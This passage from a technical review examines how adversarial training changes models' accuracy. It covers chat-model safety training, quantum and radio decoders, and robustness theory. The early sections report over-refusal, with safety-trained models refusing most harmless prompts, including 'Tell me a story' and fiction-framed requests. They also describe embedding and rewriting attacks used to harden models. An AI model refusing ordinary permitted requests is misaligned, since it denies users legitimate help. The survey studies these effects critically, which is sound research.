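FreeLB perturbs examples of the task it is meant to improve, so its attacks can regularise training on that task. Safety training instead perturbs only harmful requests, and the right response to all of them is some form of refusal. A model could minimise the first term by refusing everything, much as Mądry and colleagues' small networks gave the same answer to every input. Only the second term penalises this, and there is little reason to expect the attacks to improve ordinary answers.

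Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters each, against embedding attacks. The models also became more resistant to attacks made of real words, but their scores on general tests fell somewhat. Increasing ε made the models more robust but lowered their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Fine-tuning one model without attacks did not make it more robust.

They also found that standard tests can miss the damage. Knowledge tests usually present questions without the formatting that marks a conversation, whereas safety tests include it. In conversation, the model trained with R2D2 refused the request "Tell me a story" but accepted a politer version. It also accepted a harmful request once it was reworded, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests because of their wording.

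### General ability and refusals since 2025

More recent studies report anything from almost no loss of ability to a near collapse. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports one of the worst losses, after applying latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's hidden layers, to Llama 2. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 68% to 7.7%. The model also refused 99.6% of a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful. The study's own method, which trains on statements about personality traits instead of harmful requests, preserved general ability. However, the model still refused 97.3% of the same prompts, which is too small an improvement to matter much in practice.

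Models kept much more of their ability in *AdvChain* (2025), which trains reasoning models on adversarially constructed chains of reasoning without computing perturbations from gradients. DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, a gain too small to show that adversarial training improved its mathematical ability. Its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 49.3% on a harder mathematics competition and from 37.6% to 36.5% on programming. Qwen3-4B lost 0.6 to 1.9 points on the same three tests. Both models refused fewer harmless requests than versions given conventional safety training.

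In *CHASE* (2026), a second model learned by trial and error to rewrite harmful requests, and the defended model trained on the rewritten requests. The defended model answered more than 60% of harmless factual prompts but refused more than 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language, asked about fictional characters' privacy or were set in a game or story. Attackers often use fictional settings, so the model had learned to treat them as a sign of harm. Some of these categories are small, and the one for figurative language has only 25 prompts.

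Models that refuse more often are not necessarily safer. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The comparison shows that a model can have a low rate of harmful compliance without often refusing harmless requests, but because it covers different models, it can't show what happens when a developer trains one model harder.

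Several groups are trying to improve the attacks used in training. *MixAT* (2025) combines attacks on words with attacks on embeddings and reports more robust models than either kind produced alone. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the training prompts are too narrow, since models that resist elaborate attacks still fail when someone rephrases or translates a request. They use a second language model to generate more varied prompts and then attack the embeddings of those prompts.

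Fu and Wang looked for a mathematical reason why embedding attacks protect against changes to words. For a simplified linear transformer that solves regression problems, they proved an upper limit on the error under attack. This limit falls as the ε used in training grows, and it also depends on how strongly the embedding step stretches different directions of the input. It is lowest when the step stretches no direction very much or very little. They therefore added a penalty that makes the stretching more even, a little like the effect of Euclidean alignment on EEG channels. They report that this gave six language models a better balance between robustness and general ability than embedding attacks alone.

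## Decoders for quantum and radio error-correcting codes

Many of the gains from adversarial training came where labelled data were scarce, as with EEG. Data are rarely scarce for code decoders, because developers can simulate as many labelled examples as their computers allow. Ikeda (2025), in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, retrained a quantum decoder on attacks, and the decoder lost some clean accuracy. Other groups made decoders more accurate by training them on hard errors produced by ordinary noise rather than by attacks.

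### From failed checks to the likeliest error

The three-bit repetition code sends 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. One parity check compares the first two bits and another compares the last two. A check fails if its two bits differ, and the pattern of failed checks is the syndrome. If only the first check fails, either the first bit has flipped or both of the others have.

Suppose noise flips each bit independently with a probability of 0.1. The first explanation then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the second 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The decoder should flip the first bit back, which will be right nine times out of ten. A maximum-likelihood decoder makes this comparison for every syndrome, and no decoder can do better on this noise. It corrects any single flip and fails when two or three bits flip, which happens 2.8% of the time.

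The most likely error depends on the noise, though, and a neural decoder learns this dependence from examples. If the first bit flips only 1% of the time and the other two 20% of the time, the probability that only the first bit flipped becomes 0.0064 and the probability that only the other two flipped becomes 0.0396, so the decoder should flip the last two bits instead.

Quantum decoders use several rounds of checks because the measurements can also be wrong. Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* that many physical errors can produce the same syndrome, or pattern of check results. The decoder only has to determine whether the errors' combined effect has changed the stored information, a change known as a logical error. The surface code, a common design, arranges qubits in a grid. At distance 5, it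 can in principle correct any two simultaneous errors.

### Simulated training data

*Active Deep Decoding of Linear Codes* (Be'ery, Raviv and colleagues, 2019) points out that decoding examples take almost no effort to generate and label when the noise model is known. The simulator adds the errors, so it has the correct answers. A training program can draw new examples for every update, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise.

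Computing time still limits the supply of training examples. *Learning Neural Decoding with Parallelism and Self-Coordination for Quantum Error Correction* (2025) reports that the number of examples a network needs to match classical algorithms grows exponentially as code distance increases and as the physical error rate falls. The simulated noise also has to resemble the device's noise. On data from Google's Sycamore processor, *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) found that a neural decoder improved substantially when it used a calibrated noise model.

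### Retraining a quantum decoder on flipped checks

Ikeda's decoder was a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, here the locations of the checks. It used data from 50,000 experimental runs of a small surface code at Google. Each run gave two rounds of results at four locations, so the input was only eight bits.

Gradient steps make small changes to an input, but a bit can only be flipped, so Ikeda used reinforcement learning instead. A second network, the agent, chose bits to flip and received a reward when a flip raised the decoder's estimated probability of a logical error. It started from inputs that the decoder had correctly classified as free of logical errors. After 4,000 training episodes, the agent changed the decoder's answer on 91.2% of test inputs, with an average of 1.02 flips. Most successes came from flipping the same bit in the final round.

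Ikeda then retrained the decoder on both the original data and the attacked inputs, keeping the label "no logical error" for the attacked ones. The agent's success rate fell to 16.2%, while accuracy on clean data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A new agent, trained against the hardened decoder, found a weak point at a different location in the same round. Ikeda does not give the new agent's overall success rate, so the 16.2% only measures resistance to the old attack.

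These figures are less reassuring than they look. Only 3,970 of the 50,000 runs contained a logical error, so a decoder that always answered "no error" would score about 92%. It would also be immune to this attack, which only tries to turn "no error" into "error". Retraining may have moved the decoder towards always answering "no error", which would make it useless. Ikeda does not report the share of real logical errors that the retrained decoder missed, which would show whether this happened.

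The original decoder may also have been right about the attacked inputs. In the three-bit code, flipping the first check turns a syndrome with no failures into one that points to the first bit, and a good decoder should change its answer. An eight-bit syndrome has only 256 possible values, and ordinary noise may also produce the attacked ones. If a logical error usually causes such a syndrome, "error" is the right answer, and retraining teaches the decoder the wrong one. Small changes to a photograph rarely cause this problem because the photograph still shows the same object.

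### Choosing the worst of the ordinary errors

In *Fooling the Decoder*, Lenssen and Paler (2025) restricted their attack to errors that the noise model produces. They distinguish reliability from resistance to attack. A reliable decoder gets worse only gradually when the noise drifts or differs from the training noise. Resistance to attack depends on whether the noise model allows particular sequences of errors on which the decoder fails far more often than it does on average, and on how hard those sequences are to bring about.

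Their target was DeepQ, a decoder for the distance-5 surface code that learned by reinforcement. For each possible correction it estimates a Q-value, the future reward it can expect. The attack repeats three steps:

1. Draw N sets of errors from the unmodified noise model.
2. Keep the set whose syndrome gives the decoder the lowest Q-value for its best available correction.
3. Apply those errors and let the decoder respond.

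With N = 32 and a physical error rate of 0.1%, the stored information survived an average of 60 measurement cycles instead of about 100,000. The chosen sets rarely contained more than one error, so the damage came from which errors occurred, not how many. Choosing the sets with the highest Q-values instead increased the average lifetime, which rose from 302 to 4,482 cycles at an error rate of 0.6% when N increased from 2 to 4.

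A successful attack took about 12 such choices. Lenssen and Paler estimate the probability of a sequence this unfavourable as 32⁻¹², or about 10⁻¹⁸, and they know of no part of a current control system that would let an attacker choose errors this way. The estimate measures how selective the attack is. Early failures by chance are far more likely. With one failure per 100,000 cycles, the decoder would fail within 60 cycles about 0.06% of the time.

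DeepQ handled error rates that varied over time well, but its lifetimes fell noticeably when the researchers concentrated strong noise in one region of the grid. It also failed on 0.5% of the 1,200 two-error patterns, although a distance-5 code can correct all of them. The attack may have exploited these weaknesses, so it could be less effective against a better decoder.

Lenssen and Paler did not test any defence. They suggest adding the attack's error sequences to DeepQ's training data or storing them in a separate lookup table, and they leave open whether adversarial training could remove the weaknesses. A simpler summary of the attacks, such as where the errors occur, would probably not be enough. The errors clustered near the centre of the grid at first, but concentrating noise there shortened the decoder's lifetime only when the bias towards the centre was strong, so the order of the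 errors may matter as much as their location.

### Small perturbations of radio signals

A radio receiver gets information about how reliable each bit is, as well as which checks failed. The transmitter sends each bit as +1 or −1, the channel adds Gaussian noise, and received values further from zero are more reliable. Classical decoders for low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, in which each check covers only a few bits, use these values in belief propagation. This algorithm passes messages between bits and checks until the checks are satisfied. Sum-product is the full version, and min-sum is an approximation that takes less computation.

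Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, attacked two transformer decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT, on LDPC and polar codes. They limited the length of the perturbation to 0.001 times that of the received signal. Their attacks included a single gradient step, 20 steps of PGD, and universal perturbations, which add the same shift to every signal. An attacker can apply a universal perturbation without knowing the individual signal, and faulty hardware could produce a similar shift. The decoders round each received value to a bit to compute a syndrome, which makes gradients unreliable, so the researchers averaged the loss over small random changes to the input.

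The table shows how many words each decoder processed per failure on a 121-bit LDPC code at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 decibels (dB). Lei and colleagues computed the universal and PGD perturbations against ECCT and applied them to all four decoders.

| Decoder | No perturbation | Random | Universal | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 11,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 17 |
| CrossMPT | 17,000 | 3,800 | 880 | 55 |
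| Min-sum | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

PGD raised ECCT's failure rate about 650-fold and CrossMPT's about 300-fold, but sum-product's only 1.5-fold. The transfer to CrossMPT suggests that the two neural decoders share weaknesses that the classical ones lack. However, the researchers did not compute attacks against the classical decoders, which might have done worse against perturbations designed for them. Without any attack, sum-product was also slightly more accurate than ECCT, so ECCT's fragility on this code was not offset by better average performance.

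The effect of random noise on the neural decoders is hard to explain. Raising the signal-to-noise ratio from 5 to 6 dB removes about a fifth of the noise power and improved ECCT from 140 words per failure to 11,000. At that rate, a fall from 11,000 to 3,600 would take roughly 5% to 6% more noise power. The stated limit on length allows an increase of about five millionths. Elsewhere the researchers describe the limit as a thousandth of the signal's energy, but even that would add only 0.5%. The small losses of the classical decoders fit an increase that small. The neural decoders may have faced larger disturbances than intended, so their losses need an independent check.

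Lei and colleagues did not retrain the decoders on the attacks, so their results do not show how adversarial training would affect average accuracy.

### The argument from a known noise distribution

There is a simple reason to expect a loss. If a decoder chooses the error f(s) for each syndrome s, its average accuracy is

Σ P(s, f(s)), summed over all syndromes

where P(s, e) is the probability that error e occurs and produces syndrome s. Each term is as large as possible when f(s) is the likeliest error. A decoder that has learned the true noise perfectly therefore cannot improve. Training that makes rare errors more frequent either leaves its choices unchanged or makes some of them worse.

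Suppose the training program for the three-bit code shows double flips ten times as often as they occur in real noise. For each syndrome with a failed check, the double flip then has a weight of 0.09 and the single flip 0.081, so the decoder learns to choose the double flip. Its accuracy on real noise falls from 97.2% to 75.6%. If double flips were only five times too frequent, the decoder would still choose the single flip, and its accuracy would stay at 97.2%.

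If training found the weights with the lowest failure rate on the true noise, no other training distribution could produce a better decoder of the same design, even if that design is limited. But training usually minimises a smoother loss instead of the failure rate, and it uses a finite number of examples. Changing the examples can help with both problems.

### Training on errors the decoder failed to correct

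Be'ery and colleagues did this with weighted belief propagation, in which training adjusts how strongly each message counts. Their decoder ran only five rounds of messages. At each training step, they ran the current decoder on simulated noisy words and kept only the words in which it had reduced but not eliminated the errors. They reasoned that easy words teach the decoder little because almost any weights decode them, and that very noisy words give no useful direction for improvement.

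They tested this method, and a related one that selects words by the reliability of the received values, on three BCH codes, an older algebraic family. At moderate failure rates, the best decoders matched ordinarily trained ones at a signal-to-noise ratio up to 0.4 dB lower, or about 9% less signal power. At very low failure rates, the advantage reached 1.5 dB, or about 29% less power. The decoders needed no extra computation in use. *Efficient Active Deep Decoding of Linear Codes using Importance Sampling* (2023) reported a further advantage of 0.9 to 1 dB over one version of this approach.

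*Boosting Learning for LDPC Codes to Improve the Error-Floor Performance* (Kwak, Yun and colleagues, 2023) addresses the error floor, the region where a decoder's failure rate stops falling quickly even as the channel improves. Failures there often involve a few wrong bits that reinforce one another through their shared checks. The researchers first trained a min-sum decoder with 20 rounds of messages on ordinary noisy words, then trained additional rounds only on words that the first stage had failed to correct.

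Their experiments compared three sources of training words for the second stage:

- **Failed words from a clean channel (4.5 dB).** The second stage corrected 68.5% of new failed words from the same channel.
- **Failed words from a noisier channel (3.5 dB).** The second stage still failed on 77% of them.
- **All words from the clean channel.** The first stage had already corrected nearly all of them, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely moved from their starting values.

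In a separate test at 5 dB with 50 rounds, training the second stage on failed words cut the failure rate 11-fold, from 3.14 to 0.277 per million. A better training schedule lowered it to 0.184. Each measurement included at least 500 failures, so chance cannot explain the difference. A single large network trained all at once did not remove the error floor.

These gains are consistent with the argument from a known noise distribution. The third source in Kwak and colleagues' comparison had the true distribution of received words, but useful examples were too rare to train the weights. Filtering solved this without distorting the second stage's task, because the failed words from the clean channel are the ones that stage has to correct there, in their natural proportions. Words from the noisier channel were also hard, but they contained a different mix of errors and helped much less.

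Adversarial examples differ from natural hard examples in two ways. An attack selects perturbations by how much they raise the loss, not by how often they occur, and it keeps the original label even if another message has become more likely. Lenssen and Paler's attack is closer to natural hard examples because it simulates errors together with their true consequences. But training on sequences with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would improve average accuracy only if the weaknesses they expose also caused more common failures.

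### Higher error rates in training

A simpler way to get more hard examples is to simulate noisier conditions. Peters (2025), in *Sample importance for data-driven decoding*, explains why this can help at first and then harm. Peters calls an example bad if its error is not the most likely one for its syndrome, and important if its error is the most likely one but a simple existing decoder gets it wrong.

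Peters tested this on an eight-bit repetition code in which half the bits flipped 10% of the time and the other half 7%. The simple decoder assumes the fewest possible flips, so it has to guess when the received bits are split four to four. A network can do better on these ties by learning which bits are less reliable. But only about one example in 400 is a tie, so a training set of 2,000 contains about five.

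Raising the error rate produces more of the important examples, but also more bad ones, which act like wrong labels. In the three-bit code, raising the flip probability from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the share of bad examples from 2.8% to 21.6%. The best decoder stays the same, but a network needs more examples to find it. Across about 4,000 trained networks, Peters found that moderate increases in the error rate reduced decoding failures, while larger increases raised them again. Moderate increases also helped with quantum codes that use several rounds of checks.

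Developers of large quantum decoders also train at high error rates and then test at lower ones. Gu and colleagues trained each network at one high physical error rate, and it remained accurate at much lower rates, over a range in which logical errors became ten million times rarer. For one 144-qubit code, they report up to 17 times fewer logical errors than existing decoders. Their smallest networks, however, did worse than a standard classical algorithm. *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (2026) also reports good results at error rates below the one used in training. Lenssen and Paler found that DeepQ, when attacked at an error rate of 0.1%, made the fewest logical errors if it had been trained at 1.1%.

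Developers disagree about the best order of error rates in training. *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* describes starting at a low error rate and raising it, while *Learning Neural Decoding with Parallelism and Self-Coordination for Quantum Error Correction* recommends starting near 0.5% and fine-tuning near 0.1%.

### Noise that differs from the simulation

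The argument also depends on the training noise matching the real noise, which it often doesn't on quantum hardware. *QAdapt* (2026) describes a neural network that adapts to a range of noise environments and passes unresolved errors to a conventional decoder. The network's weights were then frozen, and on 331 unseen noise conditions it made 5.66% fewer logical errors per round than a version that had continued training on the original noise.

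That gain came from varied noise, not attacks. Adversarial training might also help a decoder whose developers have misjudged the noise, but only if the perturbations resemble the differences between real and simulated noise. Adversarial perturbations are chosen to do the most damage to the network, and there is no reason to expect drifting hardware to produce the same ones.

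## Conditions under which accuracy rises or falls

Training on attacks lowered a quantum decoder's clean accuracy but raised that of some digit classifiers and EEG decoders. The table compares these cases with the others. Changes are in percentage points, relative to training without attacks. SD is the signal's standard deviation.

| Case | Training data | Attack size | Clean data in the mix | Treatment of mismatch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
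|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, larger maxout network | 60,000 images | 0.25 of the pixel range | Yes | None | +0.4 | +71.5 (FGSM) |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 50,000 images | 8 of 255 levels | No | None | −7.9 | +45.0 (PGD) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, plain mixture | Over 1 million images | 4 levels | Yes | None | −3.2 | Stays near zero |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, AdvProp | Over 1 million images | 4 levels | Yes | Separate normalisation | +0.4 | Stays near zero |
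| Four imagined movements, same person (ABAT) | 288 trials per person | Best of several | No | Euclidean alignment | +3.5 (−4.8 without alignment) | Rises |
| Imagined movements, fine-tuning for a new user | 20% to 60% of the user's trials | 0.03 SD | No | Euclidean alignment | +0.4 | +17.5 (PGD) |
| Six imagined movements, new user (SAFE) | Nine other people's trials | 0.03 SD, and 1% of the weights | No | Alignment and batch-specific normalisation | −0.4 | +14.8 (three attacks) |
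| Pictures from fMRI, FARE-4 features | ImageNet images, then brain scans | 4 levels, on the image network | Only as a target | None | +13 | Decoder not attacked |
| Sentence pairs (RTE), FreeLB | 2,500 examples | Small change to embeddings | No | None | +2.5 | Usually rises |
| Chat models, safety training | Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | Small change to embeddings | Yes | None | Falls somewhat | Rises |
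| Quantum decoder | 50,000 runs | About 1 bit of 8 | Yes | None | −1.5 | Old attack succeeds 75 points less often |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from Raghunathan and colleagues, whose ordinary network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly and whose PGD-trained network classified 87.3%.

No single column in the table separates the gains from the losses. Two of the three gains above one point came from fewer than 3,000 labelled examples, and the third came from a decoder that nobody attacked. But scarce data did not guarantee a gain that large, since fine-tuning for a new user added only 0.4 points. The plain ImageNet mixture, the chat models and the quantum decoder all lost accuracy even though their training included clean data. Correcting the mismatch turned a loss into a gain for both ResNet-50 and EEGNet, although ResNet-50 may have benefited from the separate weights rather than the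 separate statistics. The rows also differ in many ways at once, whereas mathematical models, though simpler than any of these systems, allow one condition to change at a time.

### The case for an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the many weak features is normally distributed, with mean ηy and variance 1.

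For example, when p = 0.95 and there are 100 weak features with η = 0.2, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, and a single weak feature only 58%. The sum of all 100 weak features has a mean of 20y and a standard deviation of 10, so its sign is right with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The best combination of all 101 features is right 99.2% of the time.

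An attacker with ε = 0.4 can move every weak feature's mean from 0.2y to −0.2y, which makes the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.6 and keeps its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if ε is at least 2η, a classifier that errs on a share δ of clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

which is 19δ when p = 0.95. To see why, consider inputs whose strong feature indicates +1 while their weak features look like class −1. Among attacked inputs from class +1, 95% fit this description. So do 5% of the clean inputs from class −1. The classifier has to give both groups the same answer, so each clean error it accepts gains it at most 19 correct answers under attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and the best one in the illustration at most about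 15%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both.

They also proved that, for linear classifiers in a slightly easier version of the problem, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p on both. They found similar results on real digits. A linear classifier trained without attacks was robust when it used only pixels well correlated with the label. Adding less correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

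The theorem applies only when the strong feature is imperfect and the attack is large enough to reverse all the weak features. It can't show that photographs resemble its model of the data.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from an identity that holds for every classifier:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

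Natural error is the share of clean inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its decision changes. Robust error is the sum of the two. This sum does not itself imply a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because both terms could be zero. "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" therefore gives an example in which inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates every ε. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, since every input is within ε of the other class. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of 50% and a robust error of 50%. The conflict is unavoidable here because the attack is large enough to change the correct answer.

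The identity also led them to a training method, TRADES, which minimises the average of

φ(f(x)·y) + max over x′ within ε of x of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)

Here f is the classifier's score and φ is a loss that falls as its argument grows. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises scores that change under attack and, like virtual adversarial training, does not use the label. A larger λ gives more weight to clean accuracy.

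*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that when a model has low robustness, higher clean accuracy can mean lower accuracy on perturbed inputs. This can happen when the perturbations aren't chosen to cause errors. Suppose a perturbation changes 70% of a two-class model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. A model with 95% clean accuracy then scores 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 32% on perturbed inputs, while one with 80% scores 38%, because the perturbation corrects more of its mistakes. Worst-case attacks never correct mistakes, so this effect cannot explain the accuracy losses from adversarial training.

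### Whether real classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that no conflict between accuracy and robustness exists for real images. They measured how far each training image was from the nearest training image of another class, using the largest difference in any pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes |
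|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

All the distances between classes exceed 2ε if a handful of duplicate or very noisy images are left out of the last two datasets. Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two possible members of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every perturbation up to size r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An attack can move an input at most r from its own class, so the input stays at least 2r − r = r from any other class.

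However, the proof concerns every image that could occur, while the measurements cover only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but still expect high accuracy and robustness to be achievable on the test sets, because very similar images from different classes must be rare.

In high dimensions, a large gap between sampled points from different classes is weak evidence that the classes themselves do not overlap. In the illustration, two inputs from different classes are within 2ε = 0.8 of each other only if they differ by at most 0.8 in all 100 weak features. The probability of this is about 0.41 for one feature and 0.41¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻³⁸, for all of them. Millions of examples would almost certainly contain no such pair and would pass the distance test, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues still rules out a classifier that is both very accurate and robust on new examples.

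Raghunathan and colleagues give a simpler argument for the same conclusion. People recognise photographs and hardly notice small perturbations, so human vision is an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. Robustness to perturbations that people ignore need not stop a classifier from matching human accuracy, but it might stop the classifier from doing better.

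Overfitting may explain why training doesn't find a better classifier, if one exists. Yang and colleagues found that robust networks overfit badly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images but only 83.51% of clean test images, while an ordinary network correctly classified 93.81% of clean test images. Under attack, the gap between the robust network's training and test accuracy was about 50 percentage points.

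Dropout helped more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of robust self-training, run without unlabelled images, from 92.39% to 95.19%, close to the 96.66% of an ordinary network with dropout. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network with dropout reached 86.43%, more than 7 points behind an ordinary network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty of robust classification to generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

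### A worked example with few and many trials

The same illustration can show why attacks might help when data are scarce and do harm when they are plentiful. Suppose a simple learner sets each weak feature's weight to the average of y times that feature over n training trials. Each weight is then 0.2 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1/√n. On new inputs, the weighted sum of the weak features has a mean of about 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 in the direction of the right class, and a standard deviation of about √(100 × (0.04 + 1/n)). Its accuracy is therefore about

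Φ(0.4/√(0.04 + 1/n))

The table also gives the accuracy of a learner that weights the strong feature in the same way and adds it to the sum.

| Training trials | Weak features only | Weak and strong features | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| 100 | 96% | 98% | 95% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 99% | 95% |

Robust training tends to make a classifier rely on the strong feature alone. With 10 trials, this would raise accuracy from 90% to 95%, because the weights that standard training learns for the weak features are mostly noise. With 100 trials, it would lower accuracy from 98% to 95%. Robust and standard training are equally accurate at about 23 trials.

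The example overstates how easily adversarial training improves accuracy. First, it assumes that the strong feature is known in advance. With 10 trials, about 29 of the 100 weak features would appear to have an association above 0.4 with the label, although the true value is 0.2 for all of them. Adversarial training with ε = 0.4 would keep some weight on these features, and the gain could shrink or disappear. Second, the ordinary learner in the example is a poor one. It would reach 96% accuracy with only 10 trials if it weighted the strong feature and the sum of the weak features by their actual reliability.

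### What theory says about sample size

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, found a similar reversal in a model that they could analyse exactly. The features are independent and normally distributed, the labels contain noise, and the attack may change an input by a total length of ε. For weights θ, the worst perturbation enlarges the prediction error from |y − x·θ| to

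|y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖

so training against it shrinks the weights. When there are fewer examples than weights, ordinary training fits the noise, and shrinking the weights lowers the clean error. When examples are plentiful, ordinary training already finds nearly correct weights, and shrinking them makes the predictions worse. Even with unlimited data, the best robust weights are smaller than the true ones, so some loss of clean accuracy remains.

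Adversarial training doesn't help every network with more weights than training examples. It lowered the clean accuracy of the ViT-B16 transformer, which has far more weights than ImageNet has images.

The smallest example from Raghunathan and colleagues shows how correctly labelled extra data can raise clean error when the dataset is small. A linear model has three weights, and ordinary training has only one example, the input (0, 0, 1). Training finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data, so it sets the first two weights to zero. Their true values are 1 and 0. Adding an example at (1, 1, 0), with its correct label of 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1, and the shortest solution is 0.5 for each. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but makes the second, which was correct, wrong.

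The effect of the extra example on clean error depends on the variances of the two inputs, v₁ and v₂. The error is v₁ before the example is added and 0.25v₁ + 0.25v₂ afterward. If both variances are 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.5. If v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 9, it rises from 1 to 2.5.

They proved more generally that if the inputs' covariance is the identity matrix, correctly labelled extra examples never raise the clean error of this kind of model. Euclidean alignment makes the average covariance of EEG channels the identity matrix, so the theorem suggests another reason why attacks might do less harm after alignment. The theorem applies only loosely here, because alignment does not remove correlations over time and neural decoders are not linear models of this kind.

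On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy most when there were few labelled images, and that the loss shrank as their number grew. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few images and lowered it when there were many. Both results can be right, because adversarial training can raise accuracy by suppressing accidental patterns and lower it by distorting the rest of the model. More data weakens both effects, since ordinary training picks up fewer accidental patterns and perturbed examples distort the model less. Which effect dominates can vary with ε, the network and the way it was trained.

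More data may widen the generalization gap between robust and standard models. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied a linear classifier with bounded weights, trained on features that are normally distributed with mean μy for label y. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, used the same setting to study how the robust model's loss on clean data changes with more training data.

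With one feature, the trained weight depends on m, the average of y times the feature over n examples. Ordinary training gives the feature the largest allowed weight, with the sign of m. Robust training does the same if m is further from zero than ε, and otherwise sets the weight to zero. The table gives the average weight in the correct direction, as a share of the maximum, for μ = 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Both studies used these values in simulations.

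| Examples | Ordinary | Robust, ε = 0.5 | Robust, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At an attack strength of ε = 0.5, the gap between ordinary and robust training widens from 0.01 to 0.11 as the training set grows, then closes again. At ε = 1.5, which is larger than the feature's strength μ, the gap keeps widening. More data gives a more precise estimate of μ, and because μ is smaller than ε, robust training becomes more likely to discard the feature.

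Min and colleagues also describe a range of ε just below μ in which more data first lowers the clean loss, then raises it, then lowers it again. This part of their theorem is doubtful, because with the weights that solve the problem as they state it, the clean loss falls with every added example whenever ε is below μ. In some of their experiments with support vector machines and linear regression, however, more data did make robust models worse on clean inputs.

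These models use a linear loss, which keeps falling as scores grow on inputs the classifier already gets right, so the gap in loss can widen without the gap in accuracy widening. Still, the models show that more data does not always remove the harm from a large attack.

### Perturbations that change the right answer

If ε is large enough to change an input's meaning, the original label becomes wrong and adversarial training teaches the model the wrong answer. Chen, Min and colleagues cite Stutz and colleagues, who found that adversarial training can improve generalisation when the perturbed examples stay within the region where their label is correct.

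For photographs, the largest safe perturbation size, ε, is hard to determine. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 would allow perturbations of 0.106, or about 27 pixel levels, before any two training images from different classes could be perturbed into the same image. But people already misread some attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8 levels. Choosing a safe ε therefore requires checking whether perturbed images keep their meaning, for instance by showing a sample to people.

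The problem is worse for the quantum decoder, because flipping a single check can change the right answer, so the theorem of Yang and colleagues offers no guarantee against even one flip. Ikeda kept the original labels. A developer could instead use a simulator to estimate how often real errors produce each pattern of failed checks, and label the pattern accordingly.

Training with half the source words replaced similarly produced worse translations than ordinary training. A person cannot tell from an EEG trace whether a perturbed trial still shows an imagined hand movement. Developers can limit ε to the size of ordinary recording noise, but the direction of an attack may still matter more than its size.

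### Network size, baselines and computing cost

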